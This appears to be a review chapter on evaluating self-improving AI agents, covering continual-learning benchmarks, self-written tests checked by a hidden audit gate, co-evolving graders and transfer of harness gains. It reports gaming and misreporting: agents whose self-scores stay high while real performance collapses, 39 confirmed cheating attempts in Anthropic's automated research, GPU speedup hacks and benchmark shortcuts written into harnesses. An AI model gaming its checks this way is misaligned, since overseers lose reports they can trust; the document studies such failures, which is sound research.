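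In recent work on agents, HarnessFlow and HarnessOpt-Bench both keep search tasks separate from final-test tasks, but the two sets of tasks come from the same benchmark, so a harness can still adapt to features they share. Under Cha and Cho's design, researchers would make all their choices on one benchmark and report results on another.

### Continual Learning Bench

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) describes an online test that meets several of Farquhar and Gal's requirements. The test has six sequences of related tasks, 301 in all. Each sequence has a hidden structure that a system can work out from experience but should not know from its training.

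| Sequence | Length | What the system can discover |
|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 scans | Which channels are in use, including those silent at the moment |
| Software repair | 19 bug reports | How two software projects are organised and tested |
| Disease studies | 20 datasets | Which traits predict survival in an invented disease |
| Database questions | 40 questions | The layout and quirks of a disguised database of product reviews |
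| Poker | 120 hands | The fixed habits of three types of opponent |
| Sales forecasts | 12 years | How demand grows for groups of products and shops |

In a talk published as Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), Asawa explained that chaining together questions from an ordinary benchmark would not test learning. Solving one mathematics competition problem does little to help with the next, so a lack of improvement would not show that a system learns poorly. For Continual Learning Bench, two or three specialists in each field checked that the tasks were realistic and that experience should help.

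Some sequences change partway through. After the twentieth database question, a migration renames one table and leaves an outdated price column beside the new one. A system that relies on its old notes will get some answers wrong, while one that discards them all has to start again.

Each system goes through every sequence with its memory intact and then again with a full reset before each task. The difference in score is its gain. To compare sequences scored on different scales, Asawa and colleagues divide the gain by the room for improvement:

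normalised gain = (average with memory − average without) / (maximum − average without)

On the database questions, a system earns up to 1 point for each correct answer, with more credit for using fewer trial queries, and nothing for a wrong answer. Claude Code, a coding agent running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, earned 22.05 of 40 points with memory and 8.20 without. Its gain was 13.85 points out of a possible 31.80, or 43.6%.

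No system came close to that across all six sequences. The best average gain was 25.4%, from Sonnet 4.6 with no special memory system, just the whole history of the sequence in its context. The same model gained 18.2% when it kept a notepad instead. With GPT-5.4, the memory system ACE gained 8.6% and was the most expensive system in the study, at about $63 for one run through all six sequences.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the plain history outperforms dedicated memory systems. The results support this for ACE and the notepad, but not for Mem0, which retrieves the stored facts that seem most relevant. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 gained 20.2% and the plain history 20.1%, with wide margins of error. The leaderboard for Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* gives slightly different figures, with Mem0 ahead, 22.4% to 18.9%.

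Memory sometimes hurt performance. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad won about 317 big blinds (the standard unit of betting) over the 120 poker hands when it started each hand afresh, and 115 when it kept its notes. In one sales run, the agent decided that it had overestimated demand for a bed frame in New York and forecast flat sales of about 230 a year. A year later it decided that it had underestimated demand and forecast growth from 321 to 580. It had reacted to the latest score and overlooked the long-run trend.

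A high gain doesn't necessarily mean a good system, since a weak one has more room to improve. Asawa therefore recommends looking at the raw score, the gain and the cost together. The benchmark reports cost but doesn't hold it equal, so greater spending may explain part of a gain. The researchers also ran each reset baseline only once, and the margins of error don't include any variation in the baseline.

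None of the systems updated its weights, so the results don't cover learning through weight updates. The task sequences are also short enough to favour a system that keeps its full history. Over thousands of tasks, that history would no longer fit in a model's context, and Asawa leaves open whether the plain approach would still win.

### Testing the path as well as the endpoint

Even a careful comparison of the first and last snapshots can miss what happened between them. In SEAGym, testing only the final version would have missed the snapshot that failed almost everything. In one EvoLink-Bench run, updates put the agent 4.30 points ahead a quarter of the way through, 4.68 behind at the halfway mark and 1.23 ahead at the end. These swings may be partly noise, but anyone using the agent at the halfway mark would have had the weaker version.

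Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that evaluators should study how a system changes over time. They describe a system at any moment by its abilities and its tendencies, such as how readily it refuses a harmful request. Experience changes both, so two copies of one product can become different because their users treat them differently. A test on release day measures only the state in which every copy starts.

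They propose two tools. The first is a sandbox in which simulated users, some of them hostile, interact with the system for a long time while it learns. At intervals the evaluator pauses learning and tests offline what the system can do and how it behaves. The second is a monitor, trained on sandbox records, that forecasts how a deployed system will change.

Both tools could fail for two reasons that Pacchiardi and colleagues take from the study of dynamical systems. A tiny difference in early experience may grow until long-range forecasts become useless, as happens with the weather. A system may also have several stable patterns of behaviour, and the sandbox may never reach the harmful one. One example can show that a system has either problem, but ruling them out is much harder. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest that developers design systems that are easier to forecast, and add mechanisms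 that pause or undo learning when behaviour drifts.

This is a position paper, and we don't yet know whether such forecasts would be accurate enough to use. Its argument also depends on the product. Composer's users share one set of weights, which Cursor updates centrally, so there is only one sequence of versions and Cursor can test every release. But Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it infeasible to retest a general-purpose system after every change if it learns separately from each user. An evaluator could sample some of those users' copies, but the dangerous ones may be rare, and testing them would require access to users' private histories.

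## Experiments in which systems grade themselves under a hidden test

Researchers can measure how far the score a system gives itself can drift from its real performance by letting the system write its own tests while keeping a second test hidden from it. Guo and colleagues, who proved the limit on gates that use only evidence the agent can see, did this with programs that play five Atari games.

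Each run began with a weak game-playing program and a file of tests for it. In each of ten rounds, a language model read both files and the latest test results, then rewrote the files. The tests returned a self-score between 0 and 1. The researchers separately measured real play over 30 complete games, which were hidden from the model and used only as a final test. In these games, they slightly altered the game's behaviour, for example by having it sometimes repeat the last move instead of making the new one.

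Seven language models each worked on the five games with no acceptance gate, so every rewrite replaced the version before it. All 35 final self-scores were at least 0.70, yet 15 of the final programs played worse than random button-pressing. GPT-5.5's program for Seaquest, a submarine game, had a perfect self-score but earned 0 points in real play, where random play averages 68. Six of the 15 were only slightly worse than random play, because they lost every point at Pong and random play loses nearly every point too. Most of the other nine fell well short of random play, and none of the 35 programs reached the human reference score.

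Guo and colleagues call this mismatch the verifier-deployment gap. It occurs when the self-score stays high while real performance is low, falling or unable to recover. The gap can't be expressed as a single number, because a pass rate of 0.94 and a Breakout score of 9 are on different scales. Self-scores also can't be compared between models, because each model wrote its own tests.

An agent can end up with a bad program because it never finds a good one (a failure to discover) or because it finds one and later overwrites it (a failure to retain). Easy tests hide failures to discover. In one Breakout run with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was a failure to retain, the program's real score reached 17.6, fell to 7.5, climbed to 18.1 and ended at 12.2, while its pass rate on its own tests stayed near 100%. An acceptance gate mainly helps with failures to retain, because it can only reject bad updates,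 not write good ones.

### The sealed audit gate

Guo and colleagues' gate is called SEAL, short for Sealed Exogenous Acceptance Loop. The agent goes on writing tests and using them to find bugs, but they no longer decide which version survives. Each round works as follows:

1. The agent submits a new program and new tests, and the gate checks that they are valid.
2. The new tests produce a self-score. The researchers log it, and the gate ignores it.
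3. The gate runs the current program and the candidate on a fixed set of hidden games and averages each program's scores. These games are separate from the agent's tests and from the final test.
4. The gate accepts the candidate if its score is no more than a set tolerance below the current program's score.
5. If the candidate fails, the gate restores both the old program and the old tests.
6. The agent learns only whether the gate accepted or rejected its work.

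With b for the current program's audit score and c for the candidate's, the gate accepts when

c ≥ b − max(δ, ρ|b|)

where δ is a minimum tolerance in points and ρ is a tolerance as a share of the current score. Suppose δ is 1 point, ρ is 10% and the current program scores 12. The tolerance is then 1.2 points, and a candidate that scores 10.8 will pass.

The tolerance stops the gate from rejecting a good candidate because of a little bad luck, but it also lets the gate accept updates that are not improvements. Small losses can add up unnoticed, as they could with Composer's frequent updates. Ten updates that each cut a program's score by 10% would lower it from 12 points to about 4.

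### Results on Breakout

The fullest comparison used Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break bricks. The self-test gate in the table below also restores the old program and old tests after a rejection, but relies on the agent's own tests. In the last column, the agent sees the audit scores after a rejection. Each figure is the average real score of the final program over three runs.

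| Model | No gate | Self-test gate | Hidden audit | Audit with scores revealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.0 | 6.8 | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 7.9 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 28.0 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 11.4 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro | 19.1 | 7.6 | 35.1 | 12.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.4 | Ran out of time | 20.9 | 17.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 | 15.2 | 8.3 |

Each of the six models had a higher average score with the hidden audit than with no gate. Gemini's gain is the clearest because its three runs without a gate scored nearly the same. Doubao's average is much less certain because its three audited runs differed by up to 52 points.

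Guo and colleagues also tried two rules that constrained the agent's tests without adding outside evidence. One allowed only changes that made the tests stricter, and the other required the program to beat a trivial opponent on the agent's tests. Under each rule, four of the six models did worse than with no gate. A test can become stricter about situations that rarely come up in real play, and a program can beat a trivial opponent while playing worse than it did a round earlier.

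These comparisons did not hold the number of proposed updates equal, so some conditions may have given the agent more chances to find a good program. A smaller experiment with four of the models held that number equal. The average final score was 7.7 with no gate, 13.9 with the self-test gate and 15.4 with the hidden audit. The self-test gate raised the average score about four-fifths as much as the audit did, and for DeepSeek it scored slightly higher than the audit.

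The agents' best programs were of similar quality in all three conditions. Without a gate, their last program scored 6.9 points below their best on average. The gap was 0.5 points with the self-test gate and 0.4 with the audit. Most of the benefit seems to come from being able to refuse an update and go back. None of the conditions rejected updates at random, so we can't tell how much of the benefit came from judging updates well and how much from making fewer changes.

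Scores with the self-test gate also differed between the two experiments. GPT-5.5 scored 7.2 in the first and 19.9 in the second, and DeepSeek scored 6.8 and 16.4. Either the number of proposals matters a great deal or results vary widely from run to run. Either explanation would make the audit's 1.5-point lead hard to rely on.

Hiding the audit scores probably helped. The fully hidden audit did better than the revealed one for five models and tied for DeepSeek. If revealing the scores made no difference, the hidden audit would win all five untied comparisons only about 3% of the time. But agents that could see the scores still did better than agents with no gate for five of the six models. Ten rounds give an agent little opportunity to exploit what it learns, and in theory the possible harm grows with each further reply from the audit.

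On three other games, the audit raised the final score in 9 of 12 comparisons, left it unchanged in two and lowered it in one. Both ties were in Pong, where DeepSeek and MiniMax lost every point with or without the audit, so the gate had no good program to protect.

In a longer Breakout run with DeepSeek, the gate wrongly accepted an early update that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the real score from 17.6 to 13.8. It then rejected all 19 later candidates, whose audit scores were between 5.7 and 8.0, so the agent's real score stayed at 13.8. More audit games would make such an error less likely if it came from chance, but not if the audit games differed systematically from those used for the real score.

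### Can an agent write better checks?

Agents can sometimes write much more useful checks if they know what the checks are for. In *Blind to What They Can Fix*, Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026) had agents write programs for five kinds of task, with code to raise an alarm when something went wrong. The tasks were three games, managing a simulated web service, and compiling a daily report from several apps in a test suite called AppWorld. After the agents had improved their programs, the researchers froze each program and changed its environment. They counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original score.

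The checks written by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed 52% of the failures in Seaquest, 55% in the game Kangaroo, 64% in the web service and 89% in AppWorld. They caught every failure only in the survival game Craftax, where there were just eight. A simple rule that raised an alarm when the number of successes fell below half the usual level missed no more than 9% of the failures in Seaquest, Kangaroo and the web service. The rule wasn't available in AppWorld, because a program there gets no feedback on whether its report is correct.

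Cao and colleagues usually asked agents for checks but, outside AppWorld, did not tell them that an alarm would call them back to make repairs. When the researchers told Codex that a broken check was the only thing that would call it back, the share of failures that new programs missed fell from 69% to 6% in Seaquest and from 95% to 0% in AppWorld. False alarms rose only slightly. Three open models given the same explanation still missed 84% to 100% of failures.

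So a capable model can produce informative checks, and some of the poor tests in Guo and colleagues' experiment may be due to what the agents were asked to do. But Codex's checks had to detect that a program had stopped working, while the Atari agents' tests had to show whether a new program was better than the last, which is probably harder. Cao and colleagues' update loop also kept programs based only on their task scores, so it did not reward reliable checks.

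### Updates that change the world around them

Developers who use a hidden test to choose between updates can still choose the wrong one if releasing it changes how people behave. Suppose a new version of the shop's agent grants refunds more readily. It does well on past requests, because most of those customers deserved a refund. Once it goes live, people hear about it and start sending doubtful claims that the old version never attracted.

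Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Gets Worse*, introduced a property called improvement fidelity to describe what a test needs in such cases. For any proposed update, they compare two gains:

- The **proxy gain** is the new version's test score minus the old version's test score.
- The **real gain** is the new version's performance once the world has responded to it, minus the old version's performance in the world that had responded to the old version.

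A test has high improvement fidelity if the proxy gain and the real gain agree on which of the system's proposed updates help and which help most. A test that is accurate on average may still lack this fidelity. Suppose 100 versions have true scores spaced evenly from 0 to 1, and a test scores all of them correctly except for two neighbours, whose scores it swaps. Its average error is only 0.0002, but if the system proposes replacing the better neighbour with the worse one, the change will pass the test.

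A test is most likely to get the direction of a change wrong when the change is small. If the test's score for each version is off by at most ε, the measured difference between two versions can be off by up to 2ε. A test that is accurate to within 3 points will therefore get the direction right for any real change of more than 6 points, but it may mistake a 4-point loss for a gain. An agent that improves in many small steps will often make changes too small for such a test to judge reliably.

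Wang and colleagues tested the idea in simulations where the other players adapt, using two small poker games, Leduc and Kuhn, and Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent games. They set up 90 decisions, 30 in each of these three settings, with a fixed list of candidate updates and the option of making no change. In 51 decisions, none of the options the proxy rated best was among those that did best after the other players had responded.

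The proxy could still be useful, since a random choice among eight or nine candidates would usually miss the best one too. The count also doesn't measure the harm from each mistake, which may have been small. A separate set of 30 Leduc decisions gives a better idea of the harm. Among the updates that the proxy favoured, 2.5% made the player worse off when opponents adapted for one step and 51.7% did when opponents adapted for eight, so a short trial after release could easily have missed the damage.

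Testing every candidate in a responsive world would take a lot of resources, so Wang and colleagues developed PIVOT-KG to decide which ones to test. It starts from the scores that take fewer resources to produce and estimates how wrong they are likely to be. It then tests the candidates whose results are most likely to change the decision. Each test runs the old and new versions from the same starting point with the same random events, which removes some of the luck from the comparison.

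The measure of success was regret, the real gain of the best option minus the real gain of the one chosen. With two expensive tests per decision in Leduc, average regret was 0.046 when the tests were spread evenly and 0.009 with PIVOT-KG. The method made almost no difference in Kuhn. In Melting Pot, the main result was too noisy to be conclusive, and the method did worse in one secondary condition. In a driving simulator, it showed no clear advantage at the main test budget in two early experiments, but it cut regret from 0.0435 to 0.0055 in a redesigned one.

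All of this evidence comes from simulations, where researchers can replay the same situation with two versions of an agent. A shop can't release two agents to the same customers on the same day and see how they adapt to each one. The Atari experiment couldn't have revealed the problem because Breakout has no other players to respond. As a partial safeguard, Lu suggests fresh paired tests with an independently justified allowance for the difference between the test and real use.

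### Evaluators that change with the system

Some researchers think the evaluator should improve along with the system. In *The Red Queen hypothesis* (University of Cambridge, 2026), Alex Iacob argues that a fixed test sets a ceiling on an agent's progress. An update loop keeps whatever scores higher, so once every candidate passes, the loop can't choose among them. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026), Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues built a system in which agents and their graders improve together. They took the name from the biological hypothesis that species must keep evolving because their competitors do.

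Iacob and colleagues' system keeps an archive of versions, much like the Darwin Gödel Machine's, and each version contains an agent that does the work and an agent that grades it. One grader stays frozen for a stretch of the search and scores all the work. At set checkpoints, the system compares it with rival graders on the anchor, a fixed collection of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. A rival takes over only if a cautious estimate of its anchor score is higher than the current grader's. The system then erases all the old grader's scores and continues the search. The researchers keep a separate final test.

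One of their control experiments supports the worry about ceilings. When the reviewer never changed, the paper-writing agent ended with all 75 of its test papers accepted, although half of the human-written papers in the dataset had been rejected. This reviewer agreed with the human decisions on 78% of the anchor examples, compared with 95% for the full system's reviewer, though the 95% figure has a wide margin of error. The writing agent could not edit the reviewer, so a score can become useless in this way even when the system doesn't write its own tests.

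On each of two held-out coding benchmarks, the co-evolved coder passed only two or three more tasks than the coder from a search with a fixed evaluator. On DeepSWE, a software benchmark, it passed 23 of 28 tasks (82.1%), compared with 21 (75.0%). On Polyglot, it passed 119 of 166 (71.7%), compared with 116 (69.9%), although the co-evolving search used fewer tokens. Each figure comes from one search, and repeating the searches could reverse either result.

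The results are stronger for writing papers. Four AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the papers from the best co-evolved writer, compared with 21.8% from the fixed-evaluator search. One of the four came from the co-evolving system itself, but the acceptance rate among the other three was also higher, at about 44% compared with 26%. No human judged these papers, so they may satisfy AI reviewers better without being better science.

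The choice of grader matters more for mathematical proofs. The best co-evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, ahead of 4.07 for a hand-designed system, when the panel of graders included the one that had evolved alongside the prover. Without that grader, the co-evolved prover scored 4.03 and the hand-designed system 4.08.

On DeepSWE, a better anchor score did not guarantee better grading during the search. The system promoted reviewers because their anchor scores rose, yet every promoted reviewer before the last accepted more than 80% of the code changes that failed the benchmark's tests. The last reviewer accepted 21% of the failing changes but only 35% of the passing ones. Improvement fidelity describes this problem well, since the early reviewers had improved on the anchor but could not judge the updates the system was producing.

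The search also found its best coder after only three of the 11 reviewer replacements, so stricter grading is unlikely to explain the coder's two-task lead. Shared code is a more plausible explanation, because 83% of the accepted code changes affected parts that both the coder and the reviewer used.

The anchor is the main difference between this system and the agents in the Atari experiment, which could change their tests however they liked. *who evaluates the evaluator* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) explains that an evaluator without a fixed reference could drift until "improvement" no longer meant anything, so the known answers must stay. The paper also describes its results as early and its searches as short. So far, the case for evolving evaluators rests on a system that still checks every new grader against answers it can't change. That check limits what the grader can learn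 to judge, because the anchor can only confirm qualities that its human labels or tests already measure.

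## Do the gains carry over to tasks outside the update loop?

A hidden test usually comes from the same source as the tasks that guided the updates. The shop's 300 locked requests come from the same customers as its search set, so an agent that improves on them may be no better at handling another shop's requests. To check how far a gain carries over, researchers improve a system on one collection of tasks and test it on another. The second collection may contain new tasks from the same benchmark, tasks from another benchmark for similar work, or tasks of a kind that the update loop never included.

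### A research agent that rewrites its own code

The strongest positive case is AIDE², a system from the company Weco AI. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent edits a piece of code to raise its score until the agent has used up a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent's harness. The weights of the underlying models never change.

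Each rewritten agent worked on three kinds of task: training machine-learning models, solving contest puzzles that have no known perfect answer, and improving other agents' harnesses. The agent saw a public score for each task as it worked. The acceptance gate used a private score, computed on data the agent never saw, and kept a rewrite only if its average on that score beat the best so far. Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the gate accepted seven, which raised the private score from 0.703 to 0.778. In this run and two others, about a quarter of the scored rewrites that the gate rejected had beaten the current version on the public score.

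The private score is still an internal metric, and the outer agent saw it after every proposal, so luck and leakage could both have inflated its rise. The final version also contains a patch for a faulty scoring script, which had marked a whole task as failed whenever one test case failed. The patch may have raised the score without making the agent better at research.

Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the search. The last column shows results for a research agent that Weco's engineers developed by hand over two years.

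| Benchmark and measure | Tasks and runs | Starting version | Final version | Hand-built agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench: performance on contest puzzles | 10 tasks, 10 runs each | 1536 | 1790 | 1511 |
| MLE-Bench: standing in machine-learning contests, from 0 to 1 | 22 tasks, 3 runs each | 0.678 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench: improvement of machine-learning research code | 18 tasks, 3 runs each | 15.0% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
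| WeatherBench 2: gain in forecasting skill | 1 task, 3 runs | 0.262 | 0.793 | 0.404 |

On the first three benchmarks, the final version's gain over the starting version is more than three times its standard error. WeatherBench 2 is the most distant test, because nothing in the search involved weather or physics simulation, but it is only one task. Still, the final version found the same family of changes to the forecasting program on all three runs, while the starting version came close on at most one.

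The lead over the hand-built agent is clear on ALE-Bench but too small to distinguish from chance on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. The search started from a pared-down program, so part of its improvement was catching up with good engineering. The private score kept rising after step 47, but the version accepted at that step did about as well as the final one on every benchmark except ALE-Bench.

The accepted changes suggest why the gains carried over. The starting version put its whole history of attempts into every prompt and always refined its best attempt so far. The final version uses a short summary of that history and spreads its attempts over five different strategies. The summary cut prompts to about a fiftieth of their former size on two benchmarks. Shorter prompts allow more attempts on the three benchmarks that cap spending. The agent also improved on FML-Bench, which caps the number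 of steps instead. Five of the starting version's 54 runs on that benchmark ended early because its prompts had grown too long for the model.

The search used Gemini 3 Flash, while the FML-Bench test used GPT-5.4, so the new harness also helped a model that was not used in the search. But it made no clear difference on MLE-Bench with Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model.

Srikanth and colleagues also looked for reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the intended job. The gate had never measured this behaviour. The agents had to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors, a kind of task absent from the search. A speedup counted as a hack if it looked real in an isolated test but mostly disappeared, or crashed the program, in a real training run. The starting version hacked in 21 of 38 cases, the final version in 12 and the hand-built agent in 15.

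The agent's gains in research did not appear to carry over to improving agents, a skill that could let it speed up its own development. The researchers put the step-47 version in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 steps and compared it with the hand-built agent in the same role. The average private scores ended at 0.780 and 0.782.

Weco AI ran all these tests on its own system, and every improved version tested came from a single search. Two other complete searches produced two and four accepted rewrites, but Srikanth and colleagues report no outside benchmark results for the resulting agents. The typical result of running AIDE² again is therefore unknown.

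### Four systems on new scientific tasks

Testers from outside the development teams found much smaller gains on such tasks. In *RecurSciBench*, Xu, Qin and colleagues (2026) tested four systems. Most of the testers work at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and none of them co-wrote the papers that introduced the systems. InternAgent-1.5 updates its memory, SIA-H updates its harness, and EvoScientist updates both. HyperAgents can update both and also rewrite the code that proposes its changes. All four used the same language model with frozen weights.

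The tasks came from raw datasets in physics, chemistry, the life sciences, and Earth and space science. The systems learned from tasks based on 38 datasets, and the researchers then froze them and tested them on 20 modelling tasks from other datasets, such as forecasting surface water. Each score compares the system's error with that of a reference solution:

score = reference error / (reference error + system's error)

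A system that matches the reference scores 0.5, and one with half the reference's error scores 0.67. The original and updated versions each had up to three runs per task.

After learning from modelling tasks, EvoScientist improved by 1.42% on new modelling tasks and InternAgent-1.5 by 1.05%, while HyperAgents got worse by 1.64% and SIA-H by 3.34%. Xu and colleagues also had the systems learn from data-analysis tasks, or from modelling tasks in one science at a time. Across all 24 updated versions, the average changes ranged from -3.34% to +2.62%, and half were negative.

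The study mostly shows that any effect of the updates was too small to detect with 20 tasks, so the results don't prove harm. None of the 24 changes in average score is as large as twice its standard error, and those standard errors include only the variation between repeated tests, not between repeated learning runs.

The averages hide individual lessons that helped or hurt. After validation scores exaggerated how well its models worked, HyperAgents stored a rule to submit the simplest model when several score almost equally well. A later task was to predict the exchange of carbon dioxide between land and air for every half hour of 2018, given that year's weather and three earlier years of data. With only three years to validate on, the scores were so uncertain that a plain historical average counted as a near tie. Two of the three runs submitted the average, which ignores the weather, and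 the other blended it with a weather-based model. All three did worse than every run of the original system.

EvoScientist's lesson from chemistry, to test its models the same way the final scoring would, worked out better. Two physics tasks required predictions beyond the observed range, and in five of six runs the updated system practised on such predictions. Its physics average rose from 0.505 to 0.541, while its chemistry average didn't change. Among 96 such comparisons, some rises of this size would appear by chance, but the logs at least show how the lesson could have helped.

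EvoScientist also learned from data-analysis tasks to check its calculations, with mixed effects. It wrote a separate program to recompute its numbers in 38 of 60 test runs, compared with 2 of 60 before. On a task about cracks in metal, the check exposed a bug, and the corrected run beat all three original runs. On a task about infrared spectra, the check confirmed that the calculations were correct, but the system had chosen a poor model and did worse than before.

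### New tasks for an agent that has already improved

Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, tested whether an improved harness would cope when new tasks arrived. The three work at RELAI, which makes one of the methods they compared:

- GEPA rewrites an agent's prompt after reflecting on logs of its attempts.
- Meta Harness uses a coding agent to edit the harness code.
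- RELAI-VCL, the company's own method, can edit any part of the harness and rejects an edit that breaks a task the agent could already do.

Each method started from the same GPT-5.5 agent and could use 200 attempts to improve the agent's harness on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. The resulting agents then tried those 12 tasks and 10 new ones twice each, without further updates.

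GEPA raised the score on its 12 tasks from 62.5% to 70.8%, but its agent scored 54.5% on all 22 tasks, below the starting agent's 56.8%. RELAI-VCL had the highest combined score, 72.7%, and Wang and colleagues present it as the best at transfer.

The combined score makes the comparison less clear because more than half of its tasks had guided the updates. If the researchers reused the earlier results for those 12 tasks, subtracting them gives the results for the new ones. The starting agent passed 10 of 20 attempts, GEPA's agent 7, RELAI-VCL's 13 and Meta Harness's 14. Meta Harness, not RELAI-VCL, would then have done best on new tasks. But each method ran only one search, and gaps of a few attempts are too small to rank them.

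The edits give better evidence about GEPA. Its prompt grew from 5 lines to 103, and most of those lines were lessons about particular tasks. Meta Harness made the agent better at noticing when a command had finished and at handling malformed tool calls, which could help with almost any command-line work.

Each method then had another 200 attempts to improve on all 22 tasks. GEPA recovered to 72.7%, RELAI-VCL reached 77.3%, and Meta Harness fell from 68.2% to 59.1%. These scores don't measure transfer, because the search set now included the new tasks. Wang and colleagues suggest that rejecting regressions during the search also filters out narrow shortcuts. That is plausible, but only one method rejected regressions, and it could also edit more parts of the harness than the others.

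### Anthropic's automated alignment research

Anthropic has used Claude agents to look for better ways of training other models. The agents propose training methods and see how each one scores. The training updates the weights of a small model, and Claude itself stays the same.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery of users and giving in to prompts designed to defeat safety training. *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant*, an article about the report, describes the set-up. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours and shared a leaderboard. Each proposed method trained a fresh copy of a model with 2 to 7 billion weights for about half an hour. A separate evaluator returned scores on three to five public benchmarks, and the researchers held back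 another benchmark.

Anthropic says the agents found fixes for all ten failures, and that the best methods worked on the sealed benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also worked in Petri, an open-source tool that simulates long conversations with a hostile user. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model's score and the best possible score, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison was uneven because the humans had up to eight hours each and could not revise their methods after seeing a score.

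The sealed benchmarks were held out only at first. According to *Good Ideas Are Already Abundant*, the researchers used them to test the top method for each failure, then to choose which leading methods to try on larger models and in Petri. Petri is therefore the only test that wasn't used to choose the methods.

The same article gives the clearest example of failed transfer. One group of agents improved a model's resistance to prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, and received scores from only one benchmark, Open Prompt Injection. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark, but it made the model worse on a second (-11.9%) and hardly changed it on a third (2.0%). According to the article, these figures come from the report's appendix, and the researchers blamed adaptation to surface features of the benchmark, not memorised questions.

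The article's figures may be unreliable, because it is wrong or unclear elsewhere. It puts the difference between agents and humans on deception at about 20 percentage points, but Anthropic's own percentages differ by 65. If the prompt-injection result is accurate, it shows what a single test can miss, since all three benchmarks were meant to measure resistance to the same attack.

Anthropic's capability check was also too lenient to support its statement that the fixes did not degrade capabilities. A method failed only if its entire margin of error on a test of mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following was below the original model's score. Some methods passed even though their instruction-following scores had dropped by 9.5 to 12 points.

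Among the agents' 1,601 proposals, monitors confirmed 39 attempts to cheat on the test. Most often, an agent resubmitted identical code in the hope of a luckier score, deliberately exploiting the winner's curse. One such method reached a leaderboard's top three, but none of the confirmed cheats was among the methods the report presents.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, had shown a larger drop. In it, Claude agents worked on training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The measure was performance gap recovered, which The Decoder explains is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it reaches its full ability. On a chat dataset with two small Qwen models, human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, according to Anthropic. The agents reached 0.97 after five further days and about $18,000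 in costs.

NeuronFeed, a news site, reports that the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap on held-out mathematics tasks but only 47% on coding. When Anthropic tried the methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems, it found no statistically significant improvement. The Decoder wrote that the results had vanished in production, which is a stronger claim, since a result that isn't significant doesn't prove that the effect was zero. The test also changed both the model and the training system, so it's unclear which was responsible for the difference.

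The later tests on larger models only partly answer the question. A model 4.7 times the size of the largest one in the search would have about 33 billion weights, probably far fewer than Anthropic's production models.

### Why a held-out gain can still mislead

Even when a gain appears on held-out tasks, its cause may not be what readers assume. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (Ding, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to separate the causes of such gains. The researchers, from Amazon and New York University, applied three methods of improving harnesses to 11 language models and four benchmarks, in 25 combinations.

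For each combination, they scored two extra versions of the system. One was the starting harness with about as much computation as the new harness used, for example with several attempts at each task. The other was the new harness with any benchmark-specific shortcuts switched off. A language model looked for the shortcuts, and a person reviewed its findings. The gain then splits into three parts:

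- **Extra computation:** the score of the starting harness with more computation, minus its original score.
- **Overfitting:** the score of the new harness, minus its score without the shortcuts.
- **Remainder:** the score of the new harness without the shortcuts, minus the score of the starting harness with more computation.

Suppose a new harness raises a score from 50 to 80. The original harness scores 56 when given more computation, and the new one scores 62 without its shortcuts. Of the 30 points gained, 6 come from computation, 18 from overfitting through those shortcuts, and 6 from other causes, which may include a better design.

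Twenty-one combinations had a statistically significant gain on the search set. On average, overfitting accounted for 54% of the gain and extra computation for 14%. Some of these gains also appeared on held-out tasks, for three different reasons.

Gains on held-out tasks may come from the knowledge of a stronger model. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a new harness for a model with 0.8 billion weights. The harness was a 503-line program that never called the small model. It listed likely locations for 47 objects and contained fixed recipes, such as taking an object to the microwave to heat it. The program succeeded in every game used in the search and in 93.3% of held-out games, even though the researchers had kept some rooms and types of chore out of the search. Opus may already have known the benchmark from its training.

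Whether to call this overfitting is debatable. The program plays ALFWorld well, and the held-out score is a fair measure of that. But the score is not good evidence that the small model became a better planner, or that the same harness would work in a real kitchen.

Held-out questions can be new and still share an artefact with the search questions, meaning a feature of how people built the test that gives away answers. This happened with LiveMath, a multiple-choice test of advanced mathematics. In 21 of the 35 search questions, one choice states that another option is correct but that a stronger result can be proved, and that choice was right every time. All three methods found the pattern and wrote it into the harness in some form. The same kind of choice appears in 53 of the 124 held-out questions, and again it is always right. With one harness, a small model answered all 53 correctly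 but only 22 of the other 71.

A random split can't protect against an artefact in the test questions, because it spreads the artefact over both halves. An evaluator could remove the affected questions, report results on affected and unaffected questions separately, or use a test that other people wrote by a different method.

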